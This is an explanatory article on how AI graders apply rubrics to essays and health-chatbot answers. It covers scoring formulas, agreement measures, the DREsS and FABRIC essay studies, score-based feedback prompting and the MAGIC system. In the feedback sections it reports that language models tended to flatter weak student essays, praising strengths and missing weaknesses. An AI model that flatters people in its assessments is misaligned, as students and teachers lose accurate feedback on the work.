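# Judging essays and health answers with rubrics: how AI graders apply explicit criteria, and when that helps

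## What is a rubric, and how does an AI grader use one?

A rubric is a written set of criteria for judging a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays. More recently, researchers have begun using them to judge the output of language models, from essays to medical advice, and the judge is now often a language model too. Such a model is an AI grader, whether it replaces a human judge or works alongside one.

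An AI grader can make an overall judgment (educators call it holistic) by giving the whole text a single mark or preference. Or it can make a decomposed judgment by assessing the text one criterion at a time and then combining the results.

### One answer, judged twice

Suppose someone tells a health chatbot that they took two 500 mg paracetamol tablets two hours ago, still have a headache, and want to take two more. The chatbot replies: "Not yet. Leave at least four hours between doses, so wait another two hours. A glass of water and some rest may help. This is just a tension headache."

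An AI grader with instructions to mark the reply from 1 to 10 might return a 7. That seems fair enough, since the reply is short, clear and right about the timing, but nobody can tell from the 7 where the other three points went. Now take four criteria, with weights invented for the illustration:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to leave at least four hours between doses | +5 | met | 5 |
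| The daily limit for an adult (eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours) | +3 | not met | 0 |
| A suggestion for relief other than more medicine | +2 | met | 2 |
| A firm diagnosis that the user's message does not support | −3 | met | −3 |

The reply earns 4 out of a possible 10 points. The last criterion describes a fault, so meeting it subtracts points. The score depends on weights that somebody chose, and different weights could have produced an equally valid 7. But the score comes with reasons: the reply left out the daily limit and offered a diagnosis without grounds for one. A doctor who disagrees with the result can point to the specific line they dispute.

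### Origins in educational measurement

Human readers often disagree when they grade without written criteria. *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) analysed the grades that 53 readers, including English teachers, scientists, lawyers and business executives, gave to 300 papers by college freshmen. Each reader used their own standards. On a nine-grade scale, 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades, and the median correlation between two readers was .31. Written criteria are one way to reduce this disagreement. They also make the rubric a measuring instrument, as *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) stresses, so it can be checked for whether it covers everything it should measure and whether it measures what its makers intended.

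Developers of language models adopted rubrics for a related reason. A program can check a sum or run code, but it can't check whether an essay persuades or medical advice is sound. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the move to rubrics to about 2023. Single scores gave developers little idea why a model had failed, and models such as GPT-4 had become good enough to apply written criteria themselves.

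### Kinds of rubric

Rubrics differ in how finely they divide the judgment. A holistic rubric gives one mark for the whole text. An analytic rubric has a few broad dimensions, each with its own scale. The finest-grained rubrics use yes/no criteria, each narrow enough for a grader to mark as met or not met. Chen and colleagues call these criteria atomic. Some educators would call a list of yes/no criteria a checklist, and keep the word rubric for criteria that come with a description of each level of quality. Criteria also differ in scope. A fixed criterion applies to every text, while a case-specific one applies to a single question or conversation.

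| Kind | For an essay | For a health answer |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic rubric | Low, middle or high for the whole essay | 1 to 10 for the whole reply |
| Analytic rubric | 1 to 5 each for content, organization and language | 1 to 5 each for accuracy, completeness and clarity |
| Yes/no criterion | A statement of the writer's position in the opening paragraph | Advice to leave four hours between doses |
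| Fixed criterion | Correct spelling and punctuation, on any topic | No factual errors, on any question |
| Case-specific criterion | The cost to families, in an essay on school uniforms | The daily limit, in a reply about paracetamol |

*DREsS* (Yoo, Han and colleagues, 2024) provides a real analytic rubric. The collection includes 2,279 essays by students of English at a South Korean college, whose instructors marked content, organization and language from 1 to 5 in half points. The standard for content is a well-developed, relevant paragraph with strong reasons and examples. The standard for organization is an argument whose structure the reader can easily follow, with one main idea per paragraph. Language covers vocabulary, grammar, spelling and punctuation. The instructors used the same three dimensions for all 22 essay topics.

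HealthBench, a test for health chatbots, makes the opposite choices. According to *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026), doctors wrote its criteria, both rewards and penalties, separately for each question. The grader marks each criterion met or not met. Comparing essay results with health results therefore involves two differences at once, scales versus yes/no verdicts and fixed versus question-specific criteria. Student work can also be graded with question-specific yes/no criteria, as in RiceChem, a set of 1,240 student answers to four chemistry exam questions with 27 such criteria. But teachers have a practical reason to prefer fixed criteria, because they can show them to students beforehand, whereas a list of the facts an answer should contain would give the answer away.

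A grader can also read a page of written criteria and return a single mark, without judging each criterion separately. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes a test in which an AI grader judged correct and flawed reports using the same six checks in three forms. The checks were presented as a yes/no list, as one paragraph for an overall verdict, and as six scales from 1 to 5. The grader passed 95.8% of the correct reports with the list and with the scales, and 97.9% with the paragraph. It caught every flaw with all three. With no criteria, it passed every report that lacked a finding it should have contained. In that experiment, at least, the content of the criteria mattered much more than the form of the judgment.

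### From verdicts to a score

The usual way to combine verdicts is a weighted sum. With n criteria, let w be the weight of each and v its verdict, 1 for met and 0 for not met. Then

score = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ) ÷ W₊

where W₊ is the sum of the positive weights, the most that a text can earn. For the paracetamol reply this gives (5 + 0 + 2 − 3) ÷ 10 = 0.40. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a free software package for grading by rubric, use this formula and cut the result off at 0 and 1, so that a text with many faults cannot fall below zero. A rubric made up only of penalties starts from 1 and goes down.

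The same formula works for scales once each level has a value between 0 and 1. If the steps are even, a mark of 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes (3.5 − 1) ÷ 4, or 0.625. Even steps are an assumption, and a designer who thinks the gap between 1 and 2 matters more than the gap between 4 and 5 can set other values.

To rank two answers to the same question, the grader compares their sums. Without its last two sentences, the paracetamol reply loses 2 points for the water and rest but avoids the 3-point penalty, so the shorter reply wins with 0.50 to 0.40. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) allow no negative weights, arguing that a fault can always be reworded as a merit. For example, "a firm diagnosis without support, −3" becomes "no firm diagnosis without support, +3". This doesn't affect a ranking by sums, because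 every reply gains the same 3 points, but it does change the score out of 1. The original reply now earns 7 of 13 possible points, or 0.54 instead of 0.40. Scores from rubrics that treat faults differently are therefore hard to compare.

### A grading run, step by step

Autorubric takes the prompt (here, the user's question), the text to judge, and the rubric, then sends the AI grader a separate request for each criterion. For the paracetamol reply, the first request would contain the question, the reply, the criterion about four hours between doses, and instructions on how the grader should answer. It would not include the other three criteria.

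The grader returns a verdict of "met", "not met" or "cannot assess", with one or two sentences of explanation that cite the text. For the daily limit criterion, it might return "not met" and note that the reply gives an interval between doses but no maximum for the day. These explanations help a person check the work, but Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a model's explanation is a rationalization after the fact and may not show what produced the verdict.

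After the grader returns all four verdicts, the software puts them into the formula. A "cannot assess" verdict needs its own rule. If the grader had returned it for the daily limit, skipping that criterion would remove its 3 points from the possible total, and the reply would score 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57. Counting it as zero would keep the score at 0.40. Users can also run several graders on the same criteria and take a majority vote on each.

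Using a separate request for each criterion is meant to avoid the halo effect, a problem known from human marking in which a good impression on one point influences the judgment of the next. A single request can instead contain the whole rubric and ask for a verdict on every criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three AI graders both ways on texts from seven collections with human judgments. Its main conclusions held both ways, but they concerned cheaper substitutes for the graders, so they do not settle which way is more accurate.

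### Three uses of the result

The result usually serves as a score. In one test of *Autorubric*, two AI graders applied 931 criteria to three AI research assistants' answers to 65 questions. Both graders ranked Google's assistant first, OpenAI's second and xAI's third, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant under only one grader.

The separate verdicts can also become comments for a writer. Han, Yoo and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-tutor in EFL Writing Education*, gave a model the rubric and a student's essay scores and had it write feedback on each dimension. The writer can also be a model. Rao and Callison-Burch had a small model review scientific papers from a vague one-line instruction, collected the criteria that its reviews failed, and passed them to another model to rewrite the instruction. The average score rose from 0.47 to 0.85 after one revision. The same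 grading model supplied both the comments and those scores, which makes the method look slightly better than it is. With a different grader and fresh reviews, the average rose from 0.58 to 0.74.

Finally, the score can be used as a reward in reinforcement learning. A model produces many answers, each answer receives a number called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A rubric can supply the reward for tasks where no program can check the answer.

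### Measures of agreement

Researchers usually test an AI grader by comparing its verdicts with those of teachers or doctors. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of verdicts that match. When the verdicts are marks on a scale, this is called exact agreement. Adjacent agreement also counts marks within one point of each other.

Percent agreement is easy to inflate. Suppose a doctor marks 90 criteria as met and 10 as not met. A grader that returns "met" every time, without reading the answers, agrees with the doctor on 90% of them. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of graders, giving every reply in one set of chatbot replies the same ratings matched the human ratings 60.0% of the time, while the three AI graders matched them 39.2% to 54.6% of the time.

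Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement), where expected agreement is how often two judges would agree by chance if each kept their own overall proportions of "met" and "not met" verdicts. The lazy grader's observed and expected agreement are both 0.90, so its kappa is 0. Suppose another grader reads the answers, spots five of the doctor's ten "not met" criteria and wrongly fails five others. It also agrees with the doctor on 90% of criteria, but its expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so its kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44.

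Macro F1 addresses the same problem in a different way. For the class "met", precision is the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the doctor agrees with, and recall is the share of the doctor's "met" verdicts that the grader also marks "met". F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so both classes count equally even if one is rare. The lazy grader gets 0.95 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 is 0.47, compared with 0.72 for the grader that reads. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) describes a weighted average for essay marks, in which each class counts in proportion to its size. That average would give the lazy grader 0.85.

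For marks on a scale the most common measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), according to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025). A grader that gives a 4 where the teacher gave a 5 has made a smaller mistake than one that gives a 2, and QWK penalizes each gap by its square. Take five essays:

| Essay | Teacher | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
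| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Each grader matches the teacher on three essays out of five, and each has a plain kappa of 0.50. The formula in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) amounts to

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap observed ÷ average squared gap expected by chance)

The expected gap is the average squared gap across all 25 pairings of a teacher's mark with a grader's mark. The squared gaps add up to 70, so the average is 2.8. Both graders have the same expected gap because they gave the same set of marks in a different order. Grader A's observed gaps are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their squares average 0.4, so its QWK is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 2.8 = 0.86. Grader B missed twice, by three points each time, so its squared gaps average 3.6 and its QWK is −0.29, which is worse than chance.

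In automated essay scoring, a QWK above .70 generally counts as acceptable and one above .80 as strong, according to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026). *Beyond Holistic Scores* follows another convention, which calls anything from 0.60 to 0.80 substantial, so a QWK of 0.65 is substantial by one standard and less than acceptable by the other. A grader can also reach an acceptable QWK despite a consistent bias. If a teacher gives four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a grader gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the QWK is 0.71 even though every mark is a point too low. When nearly all marks are alike, any correction for chance can mislead, which is why *Exposía* (2026) reports agreement without one and *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) adds adjacent agreement. A plain Cohen's kappa is not comparable to a QWK because it treats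 every difference, however small, as complete disagreement. When other teachers re-marked a tenth of the new DREsS essays, Yoo and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of only 0.193, but this was on a nine-step scale where marks could differ by as little as half a point.

Paired AUROC is the share of pairs in which a grader gives the better text the higher score, with each tie counted as half. It requires knowing which text in each pair is better, but no human marks. Farrow and colleagues used it on 490 pairs of medical answers, each with one correct answer and one containing a hallucination, a statement that sounds convincing but is factually wrong. If the correct answer scores higher in six pairs out of ten, ties in three and loses in one, the paired AUROC is 0.75. A perfect grader gets 1. A value of 0.5 means the scores do not separate the two kinds of answer. A grader can get 0.5 by scoring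 the wrong answer higher in half the pairs or by giving both answers the same score in every pair.

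## How did Han and colleagues score essays and write feedback by criterion?

In 2023 Han and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, described FABRIC, a system that marks a student's essay for content, organization and language and then writes comments on each. A small language model learned to score new essays from marks that university instructors had given their own students' essays. A second model, gpt-3.5-turbo, which ran ChatGPT at the time, received the predicted scores and wrote the feedback. Students wrote the essays, so the only AI writing the experts later judged was the feedback. The group has since published the two parts separately, the scoring as DREsS and the feedback as LLM-as-a-tutor.

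### The essays and the instructors' marks

The essays come from English courses taught between 2020 and 2023. Students had 40 minutes in class to write an essay arguing a position, once at the start of the semester and once at the end. The essays average 313 words. FABRIC used 1,782 of them, and the later DREsS collection has 2,279. Yoo and colleagues wanted the marks students get in a real course, so the students' 11 instructors marked the essays. Most earlier public collections had only one overall mark per essay, or marks from people with no training in teaching writing.

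Only one instructor marked each essay, which is normal for a course but leaves no second mark to compare with the first. The instructors trained with a scoring guide and agreed on marks for two sample essays, and the spread of marks did not differ significantly from one instructor to another. However, a similar spread doesn't show that instructors would give the same essay the same mark. Two instructors could read the same essays and each give half of them a 3 and half a 4, yet disagree about every one.

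The only second scores come from the re-marking mentioned earlier, in which Yoo and colleagues had five people with a South Korean state certificate for teaching English mark 227 of the essays again. Cohen's kappa was 0.193, which researchers usually call slight agreement, though Yoo and colleagues consider it substantial for such a subjective task. They report it in a preprint of the DREsS paper but not in the 2025 conference proceedings version.

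The quadratic weighted kappas (QWKs) of essay-scoring software are often three times as high. That doesn't mean the software agrees with instructors better than other teachers do, because a plain kappa can't be set beside a QWK. An invented example shows how far the two can differ:

| Essay | Instructor | Second marker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
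| 5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The two markers give the same score on one essay in five, which is what chance would give, so their plain kappa is 0. But their scores are never more than half a point apart. The squared difference between their scores averages 0.2, against 1.0 by chance, so their QWK is 0.80.

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, use a QWK formula that penalizes a half-point gap one sixty-fourth as much as a gap between 1 and 5, while plain kappa penalizes both equally. A plain kappa of 0.193 could therefore come from instructors who usually differ by half a point or from instructors who often differ by two. A QWK for the same 227 essays would distinguish these cases, but Yoo and colleagues report only plain kappa. Without the QWK, nobody can tell how close to the instructors' marks a scoring model could reasonably get.

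### Making weak essays out of good ones

Low marks are rare in the collection. Yoo and colleagues attribute this to instructors who avoid them so as not to discourage students. A model that learns from these marks sees few weak essays, so the group made some. Their method, CASE (corruption-based augmentation strategy for essays), takes an essay that earned at least 4.5 on a criterion, damages some of its sentences and gives the result a lower score. The target score determines the amount of damage:

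damaged sentences = sentences in the essay × (5.0 − target score) ÷ 5.0

The program rounds the result to a whole number. For an essay of 20 sentences and a target of 3.0, the formula gives 20 × 2.0 ÷ 5.0 = 8 damaged sentences. A target of 4.5 takes two, and a target of 1.0 takes sixteen. The kind of damage depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | Damage | Essays made |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Replace sentences with ones from essays on other topics | 8,307 |
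| Organization | Swap randomly chosen pairs of sentences | 31,086 |
| Language | Replace sentences with badly ungrammatical ones | 792 |

Han and colleagues took the ungrammatical sentences from a public collection of learners' errors and kept only the 605 that needed more than ten corrections each.

The damaged essays get their scores from the formula rather than from teachers, and the formula takes off the same amount for every damaged sentence. The damage is also cruder than most students' mistakes. One real essay that scored 1 on all three criteria discusses health and exercise at college. It stays roughly on topic but has no thesis and no supporting examples. Swapping sentences in a good essay or inserting an off-topic one doesn't produce that kind of writing. So the test of CASE is whether a model trained on these essays gets better at marking real ones.

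The group also tried having GPT-4o write weak essays. They gave it five examples by real students, a target score and an instruction to include learners' mistakes. A scoring model trained on the classroom essays then marked 900 of GPT-4o's essays, spread evenly over all nine score levels. GPT-4o could not write badly enough, and the essays averaged more than 4 out of 5 on every criterion. The QWK between intended and predicted scores was 0.225 for GPT-4o's essays and 0.661 for the CASE essays.

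### From 0.471 to 0.685

The group built the scoring model by training BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, further on marked essays. Before applying CASE, they set aside a fifth of the classroom essays for the final test and another fifth for tuning, so that no damaged copy of a test essay could end up in the training data.

They also added 6,515 essays from older collections that people had marked by other rubrics. Those marks needed converting. One collection had separate marks for style and for conventions such as punctuation, for example, and the group combined them into a language mark with weights of 0.66 and 0.33. The table gives BERT's QWK on the classroom essays as the training data grew:

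| Training data | Content | Organization | Language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom essays | 0.414 | 0.311 | 0.487 | 0.471 |
| + older collections | 0.599 | 0.593 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| + CASE essays | 0.642 | 0.750 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

The 45.44% improvement reported in the abstracts of both the FABRIC and DREsS papers is the whole rise from 0.471 to 0.685, as a share of 0.471. It combines two changes. The older essays, which people had marked, raised the total to 0.551, and CASE then raised it to 0.685, an increase of 24% from 0.551.

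That doesn't quite settle how much each set of essays helped, because the order in which they are added matters. In an additional test, Yoo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on each mix of data. Adding CASE essays directly to the classroom essays raised the model's total from 0.464 to 0.692, about as high as it got with the older collections included. So the older essays may contribute little once the CASE essays are included. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because the model was trained for the same number of steps on each mix. Essays that GPT-4o wrote on request brought the total only to 0.467.

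Most of the gain from CASE was in organization, which rose by 0.157 in the last step, while language rose by only 0.020. The supply of damaged sentences may partly explain the difference. Any good essay can provide its own sentences for swapping, but all the language damage drew on the same 605 sentences, and making more than a few essays this way gave worse results.

GPT-NeoX, a larger model with 20 billion parameters, scored only slightly higher than BERT on the classroom essays alone (0.475 against 0.471). Even the best totals, 0.685 for BERT and 0.691 for Llama, are just below the 0.70 that many researchers in automated essay scoring treat as acceptable. BERT's figures for the classroom essays are identical to three decimals in the 2023 and 2025 papers, although the collection grew by 497 essays in between, so they probably date from the smaller collection.

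### Asking a chatbot for the scores

A teacher without thousands of marked essays can't train a scoring model, but can paste an essay into a chatbot and ask for three marks. The group tested this with gpt-3.5-turbo in 2023 and with GPT-4o in May and June 2024, using four versions of the request. These are the total QWKs:

| Request | gpt-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the three criteria only | 0.336 | 0.304 |
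| With sample essays and marks (two for gpt-3.5-turbo, five for GPT-4o) | 0.346 | 0.428 |
| With an explanation of each criterion | 0.364 | 0.259 |
| With a request for feedback as well | 0.385 | 0.290 |

All of these results are below BERT's with the classroom essays alone. Surprisingly, explaining the criteria to GPT-4o (third row) lowered its agreement with the instructors from 0.304 to 0.259, and agreement fell on each of the three criteria. The same kind of explanation had helped gpt-3.5-turbo a little. On a test set of about 450 essays, changes of this size could be partly due to chance.

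A larger test points the same way as the GPT-4o result, however. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, had five open-weight models mark 8,487 DREsS essays, once with only the names of the criteria and once with the full rubric text. Agreement fell for all five, and all five became harsher:

| Model | QWK, names only | QWK, full text | Average error, names only | Average error, full text |
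|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.414 | 0.394 | −0.19 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.371 | 0.342 | −0.39 | −0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.267 | 0.216 | −0.64 | −0.85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.123 | 0.100 | −1.11 | −1.29 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.091 | 0.074 | −1.33 | −1.49 |

The average error is the model's mark minus the human mark, so the last model with the full text scored essays an average of 1.5 points lower than the human graders did, on a scale whose top and bottom marks are four points apart.

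The wording of the rubric may be the cause, because its explanations describe only excellent work and not what earns a 2 or a 3. A model that compares a learner's essay with that description will mark it low, while the instructors know what to expect from their own students. This would explain both the harsher marks and why GPT-4o did better with five marked essays, which show what a given mark means in this college. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because Kucia and colleagues also saw the best model do worse with the full text on another collection, where the rubric did describe every level.

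About three quarters of the essays came from the older collections, so the QWKs in that table aren't directly comparable with those of Yoo and colleagues, who tested only on classroom essays. A model that is too harsh by a steady amount is easier to fix than its QWK suggests. Kucia and colleagues propose marking a small sample by hand, measuring the model's average error and adjusting its scores by that amount.

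Hong and colleagues take correction further with RULERS, a system they tested on DREsS and three other collections. A language model first turns the rubric into a checklist, which the software then freezes so that the AI grader uses the same one for every essay. For each item, the grader returns 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and cites evidence from the essay. The software adds up the verdicts for each criterion and divides by the maximum possible total, so verdicts of 2, 2, 1 and 0 give 5 ÷ 8, or 0.625. Finally, it uses 200 human-marked essays to learn how these results correspond to human marks.

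On ASAP 2.0, a collection of essays by American school students, this raised GPT-4o's QWK from 0.443 with a single overall mark to 0.712. An older checklist method without the last step reached only 0.447. The comparison is uneven because the other methods did not get the 200 marked essays, but Hong and colleagues report further tests in which the human marks alone could not account for the gain.

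All these scores come from models released between 2023 and 2025, so they are weak evidence of how the strongest models of 2026 would perform on the same essays.

### Putting the scores into the feedback prompt

A student can't tell from a score alone what to change. Han and colleagues interviewed six students at the college. All six wanted both scores and comments, but only two had ever received comments from an instructor. Four preferred specific criticism to praise.

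Han and colleagues prompted gpt-3.5-turbo to act as an English writing teacher and give feedback on each criterion. The prompt included the rubric, the essay topic and the student's essay. Twenty-one experts in English education rated the feedback on scales from 1 to 7, giving it 5.93 for positive tone, 3.72 for directness and 3.41 for helpfulness.

The group's remedy was to add the trained scoring model's predicted scores for the essay to the prompt, with an instruction to write feedback according to them. The 2023 paper calls this EssayCoT, after chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. In EssayCoT, the intermediate step is a set of scores from another model. The 2024 version calls the method score-based prompting.

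In one published example, an essay had a language score of 2.5 out of 5. With the plain prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo generated feedback praising the essay's "wide range of vocabulary and collocations", a phrase copied from the rubric's description of the best work. With the score in the prompt, the feedback identified the misspelling "nowdays", awkward phrasing, and errors in punctuation and capitalization. In another essay, which scored 2.5 for content, a student named three problems in Korean society. The plain feedback described the content as strong and persuasive, while the score-based feedback noted that the essay only touched on each problem and lacked reasons and examples.

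### What the experts thought of the feedback

In the 2023 test, 13 experts in English education compared the two kinds of feedback on 20 essays. They preferred the score-based feedback 52.86% of the time and the plain feedback 28.57%. They also judged the feedback on level of detail, accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. Plain prompting did better only on level of detail. Han and colleagues don't consider this much of an advantage, because the extra detail was often a summary of the essay, which its author hardly needs.

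The 2024 version reports a larger margin. Its 21 experts preferred the score-based feedback in 74.38% of comparisons and the plain kind in 12.50%, and saw no difference in the rest. Score-based feedback was also significantly better on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness for all three essay criteria. The experts found it more negative and more direct, even though it was shorter, averaging 4.2 sentences instead of 5.0. They did not agree closely, with a Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two judges) of 0.22.

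These tests are good evidence that experts prefer feedback based on scores, but they show less clearly why. The scores may help because they are accurate and direct the model to each essay's real weaknesses. Or they may help only because many of them are low, which makes a model that tends to flatter more likely to criticize. A comparison with feedback based on arbitrary low scores would help distinguish these explanations. The difference matters in practice because the scoring model is sometimes wrong, and a wrong score in the prompt could lead the feedback model to find faults that aren't there or miss ones that are.

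In *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation*, Stahl, Nehring and colleagues (2024) asked models to score essays by American school students and comment on them in a single response. They varied the order of the two tasks, the role they gave the model and the number of examples. Commenting on an essay helped the models score it, but scoring it had little effect on how helpful the comments were.

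The two results are easier to reconcile than they first appear. In the study by Stahl and colleagues, the model produced its own score, so the score added no information that the model didn't already have. If it was too generous to the essay, it could be too generous in both places. Han and colleagues took their scores from a separate model that had learned from instructors' marks, so the scores could contradict the feedback model's first impression. They also supplied one for each criterion instead of a single mark for the essay. Which of these differences accounts for the result is still a guess. (Training a feedback model on rubric scores, instead of just showing it the scores, is another possibility, and a later section covers it.)

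### One grader for each criterion

*MAGIC* (Jordán, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a newer system, separates the criteria further. Five copies of a language model each receive the essay and the rubric for one criterion only: response to the instructions, treatment of the issue's complexities, organization, vocabulary or grammar. Each copy returns a mark and comments. A sixth copy, the orchestrator, reads the essay and all five reports, then produces the overall mark and the final feedback.

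The test used 48 practice essays for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school, with official marks from 1 to 6. For comparison, the same models gave each essay an overall mark and feedback in one go:

| Model | QWK, single prompt | QWK, MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.605 | 0.731 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.607 | 0.762 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.613 | 0.766 |

All three models did better when the criteria were scored separately. The orchestrator's own mark also agreed with the official marks better than a plain average of the five separate marks did. Jordán and colleagues suggest that the official graders gave some criteria more weight than others, and that the orchestrator's mark reflected this. If so, part of the benefit came from making an overall judgment after the separate ones.

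The sample is small, and the exam's publisher had put the essays and their marks online, so the models may have seen them in training. MAGIC's QWK of 0.766 also doesn't mean that it marks essays more accurately than BERT, which got 0.685 on DREsS, because QWK depends on how widely the marks are spread. A grader whose squared errors average 1.0, about the same as MAGIC's with its best model, would get a QWK of 0.83 if the human marks and its own were both spread evenly from 1 to 6, where the average squared gap expected by chance is 5.8. If both were spread evenly from 3 to 5 in half points, the average squared gap expected by chance would be only 1.0, and the QWK would be 0. A high QWK is therefore much easier to get on a set of practice essays that covers every level than in a class where most students get similar marks.

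Jordán and colleagues also compared MAGIC's feedback with the published human commentaries on the same essays. An AI judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, preferred MAGIC's feedback 69% of the time, averaged over five criteria. Two members of the research team made the same comparison, and a third settled their disagreements. They preferred MAGIC's feedback only 52% of the time, close to a tie, even though they had helped to build the system. The commentaries are also a modest standard, since they are mainly meant to explain a mark rather than to help a student revise.

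MAGIC was better than the human commentators at pointing out strengths but worse at pointing out weaknesses. So the lean towards praise that Han and colleagues found in gpt-3.5-turbo persisted with newer models and separate criteria. On the weakest essays, MAGIC wrote up to twice as many words as the human commentators. Some instructors whom Han and colleagues interviewed had worried that too much feedback would overwhelm students.

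### What students did with it

Han and colleagues also tried their system in a writing course with 33 students. Each student wrote an essay and rated it on the three criteria, then saw the predicted scores and the AI feedback. Next, the student worked on the essay with ChatGPT through an online platform and filled in a questionnaire. Students could repeat the process.

Students rated the feedback about 6 out of 7, and reported more confidence in their essays and a better understanding of each criterion. But the trial had no control group, so we can't tell how much of this was due to the feedback rather than to spending more time on the essay or discussing it with ChatGPT. The questions were also leading, since they asked students how far they agreed that their confidence and understanding had increased. Students were judging their own progress, and the trial did not include teachers' marks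 for the essays before and after revision. More confidence in an essay is a good outcome only if the essay has improved.

Stahl and colleagues cite work by Meyer and colleagues (2024) in which feedback from a language model, using a single manually written prompt, improved students' revisions, motivation and mood. This is some evidence for using AI feedback in class, but it doesn't show whether adding a score for each criterion, as Han and colleagues did, leads students to revise any better.

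## What do rubrics show about essays written by AI?

Most essay rubrics were made for learners, who misspell words, lose track of their argument and leave out reasons. Language models make few of these mistakes, so they get good grades. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence. A Pragmatic Guide for Educators* describes a test at the University of Reading in which researchers mixed ChatGPT's exam answers with students' answers without telling the markers. The markers gave ChatGPT's answers equal or higher grades and almost never flagged them. Those were overall grades, but other researchers have had AI essays marked on each criterion separately.

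### Teachers mark ChatGPT's essays

*A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* (Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, 2023) compares 90 student essays, each on a different topic, with ChatGPT essays on the same topics. The student essays came from a forum where learners of English post their work for advice. The researchers asked ChatGPT for an essay of about 200 words on each topic, once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4. During a training course on ChatGPT, 111 German secondary school teachers each marked up to six essays, scoring them from 0 to 6 on seven criteria, without knowing who or what had written them.

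| Criterion | Students | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's lead over students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and completeness | 3.58 | 4.24 | 4.54 | 0.96 |
| Logic and composition | 3.64 | 4.29 | 4.64 | 1.00 |
| Expressiveness and comprehensiveness | 3.42 | 3.90 | 4.23 | 0.81 |
| Language mastery | 3.90 | 5.03 | 5.25 | 1.35 |
| Complexity | 3.72 | 4.20 | 4.60 | 0.88 |
| Vocabulary and text linking | 3.78 | 4.41 | 4.81 | 1.03 |
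| Language constructs | 3.80 | 4.47 | 4.73 | 0.93 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored higher than the students on every criterion, by the widest margin on language mastery. GPT-4 was significantly better than GPT-3.5 only on logic, complexity and vocabulary. The difference of 0.22 between the two models on language mastery was not statistically significant.

The students were not native speakers, and the gap in language would probably have been smaller if they had been. The teachers also had only half an hour to give six essays seven marks each. At that pace, the halo effect could easily have raised all seven marks for a fluent essay.

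Herbold and colleagues also noticed that every ChatGPT essay began its conclusion with the words "In conclusion". None of the seven criteria covers repetition across essays. A criterion probably couldn't, because a rubric applies to one essay at a time and the phrase is a weakness only when 180 essays share it.

### Students who write with a model's help

Many essays are now written partly by a student and partly by a model. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (Susanto, Woo and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of secondary school students in Hong Kong who were learning English. In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, 44 students wrote stories with GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which could supply a few sentences at a time. After the release, 46 others wrote feature articles with chatbots such as ChatGPT, which could produce a whole article. The students highlighted the text that came from a model. One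 of the researchers and an experienced English teacher then used the rubric of Hong Kong's school-leaving exam to mark each piece for content, language and organization, the same three dimensions as in DREsS.

The top 30 students in each group got similar marks. Further down the ranking, students who used the newer models did much better, with average totals often nearly twice as high. The weakest writers gained most in content, then in organization, and least in language, whereas in Herbold and colleagues' results the models' biggest lead was in language. One possible reason is that the older models could already supply correct sentences, so the newer ones mainly added ideas and organization.

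The comparison can't show how much of this was due to the models, because the two groups were different students writing different kinds of text. Susanto and colleagues also measured gains as ratios, so a one-point rise counts as 100% from a mark of 1 but only 25% from a mark of 4. Their list of available models includes Claude 3.5 and Gemini, which came out after the data collection ended in June 2023, so it isn't clear which models the second group used.

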